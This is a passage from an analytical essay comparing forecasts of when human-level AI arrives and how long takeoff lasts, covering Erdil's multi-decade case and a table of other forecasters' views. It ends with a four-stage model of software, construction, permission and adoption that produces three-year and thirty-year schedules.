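Epoch AI published the best-known case for later dates, though many of its staff expected human-level AI sooner. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put the median date for AI that can do all remote work about 20 years away. Erdil estimated that such work costs around $20 trillion a year worldwide, and calculated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years at its recent exponential growth rate. But fast-growing industries usually slow down, as internet companies did after 2000, so he assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

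Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed much since. Revenue in the latest quarter was equivalent to about $460 billion a year. If that kept doubling annually, it would pass $20 trillion in 2032, about the same date that the unslowed trend gave in 2025. If Erdil's slowdown started now, each doubling would take 1.4 times as long as the last, and revenue would reach $20 trillion in about fourteen years. Most of the difference between 2032 and the early 2040s comes from assuming a slowdown that has not yet appeared.

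Erdil's second argument is that he expects AI, at first, to need at least as much computation to run as the human brains it replaces. In 20 years, at past rates of improvement, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computation of all human brains. If he is right, the compute requirement would delay human-level AI considerably, but his argument depends on AI being no more efficient than brains at ordinary work.

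He also doubts the software loop, because AI research needs experiments and real-world data, and a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work. But Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips at most doubled.

In November 2026, Erdil, who had by then joined Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up its own research with a fixed supply of chips. They agreed that their two probabilities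 are not very far apart and that either is high enough to require serious planning.

### Late starts and slow takeoffs

The main forecasts measure different periods, and several simply count from the date of publication.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of intellectual work | AI could do all of it | about 3 years | the last 80% needs 10,000 times the effective compute |
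| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | superhuman coder | superintelligence | about 1 year | AI speeds up research hundreds of times without more compute |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | full automation of coding | superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years | research taste improves quickly |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | publication | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's estimate is right and the gains continue |
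| Cotra, November 2026 | publication | superintelligence | under 1 year, by naive extrapolation | faster research keeps compounding |
| Patel, November 2026 | publication | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 | AI research is as easy to check as mathematics |
| Christiano, November 2026 | interview | superintelligence | one-in-three chance within 1 year | developers don't slow down |
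| Erdil, April 2025 | publication | AI does all remote work | about 20 years | revenue growth slows and software alone can't speed things up |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | invention of a method | full economic effects | decades | people and organisations set the pace |

None of the fast forecasts in the table extends to a transformed economy. Christiano could be right about superintelligence in 2027 even if world growth didn't reach 30% until 2057.

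Erdil mostly expects takeoff to start late. Once AI has automated much of the economy, he thinks explosive growth is plausible, because the world could then build chips, collect data and invest much faster. His earlier remarks suggest a longer takeoff. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median estimate for when American growth will exceed 5% at 30 to 35 years or more from March 2025. Combined with his essay a month later, that would leave ten to fifteen years between AI that does all remote work and even modestly faster growth.

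In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change after AI becomes capable, as do Jones and Tonetti in most versions of their weak-links model. Naam doubts that AI's help with AI research can sustain itself at all. Bodkin assumes that AI learns real-world judgement more slowly, but this delays expert-level AI by only twenty months. Governments could also choose to delay the takeoff. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

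Takeoff could be shorter if human-level AI arrives later. In 2027, there would be few capable robots, and firms would still use AI for little of their work. By 2045, after two decades of building and gradual adoption, much of the equipment could already be in place. If human-level AI arrives early, AI itself may improve faster, as in the AI Futures Project's simulations, but the economy may take longer to catch up.

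### Two schedules from the same stages

One way the forecasts could fit together is if takeoff has four stages. The software stage turns human-level AI into AI that can design and run most of an economy. The construction stage supplies the robots, chips and power. The permission stage covers permits and product approvals, and in the adoption stage firms reorganise. Takeoff ends when the economy has gone through all four stages and grows by 30% a year.

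| Stage | Three-year schedule | Thirty-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Software | years 0–1 | years 0–6 |
| Construction | years 1–3 | years 6–16 |
| Permission | years 1–2 | years 16–22 |
| Adoption | years 1–3 | years 22–30 |

In the three-year schedule, construction, regulatory approval and adoption run in parallel once the software is ready. Regulators examine designs while builders are still working, and firms reorganise before all the machines arrive. In the thirty-year schedule, each stage starts only when the previous one is finished. Regulators examine only finished products, and firms change nothing until they have approval.

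The lengths are illustrative. One year for software matches the AI 2027 forecast, and six is how long AI would need if it gained judgement only through real-time experience. Companies take about two years to build a chip factory, while at Binder's growth rates electricity generation would take roughly ten years to double five times. One year is typical for an ordinary drug review, and six is within the usual range for certifying a new aircraft. Adoption in two years would require new firms to replace old ones very quickly, and even adoption in eight years would be much faster than the spread of electric motors.

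The next table changes one assumption at a time, giving each schedule the other's length for that stage, or the other's order.

| What changes | Three-year schedule becomes | Thirty-year schedule becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software stage | 8 years | 25 years |
| Length of construction | 11 years | 22 years |
| Length of permission | 7 years | 25 years |
| Length of adoption | 9 years | 24 years |
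| Order of the last three stages | 6 years | 16 years |

No single change turns one schedule into the other. The three-year schedule holds only if every stage goes quickly, and slow construction alone stretches it to eleven years. The thirty-year schedule requires several long delays that hardly overlap. Letting its last three stages overlap shortens it by fourteen years, more than speeding up any one of them does.

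Once construction and adoption overlap, speeding up construction saves much less time. In the sixteen-year version, cutting construction from ten years to two saves only two years, because adoption still takes eight. Cutting the software stage from six years to one saves all five, because the other stages can't start until it ends. But even an instant intelligence explosion would take only six years off the thirty-year schedule, so the software stage can't explain most of the gap between three years and thirty.

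These results depend on how long each stage could take if it went slowly. If AI spread at the pace electric motors did, it would need about 28 years to go from doing 1% of the work to doing half of it. Adoption that slow would turn the three-year schedule into a 29-year one, even if all the factories were built and all the permits granted by year three. Such slow adoption seems unlikely for most office work but more plausible in hospitals and public services.
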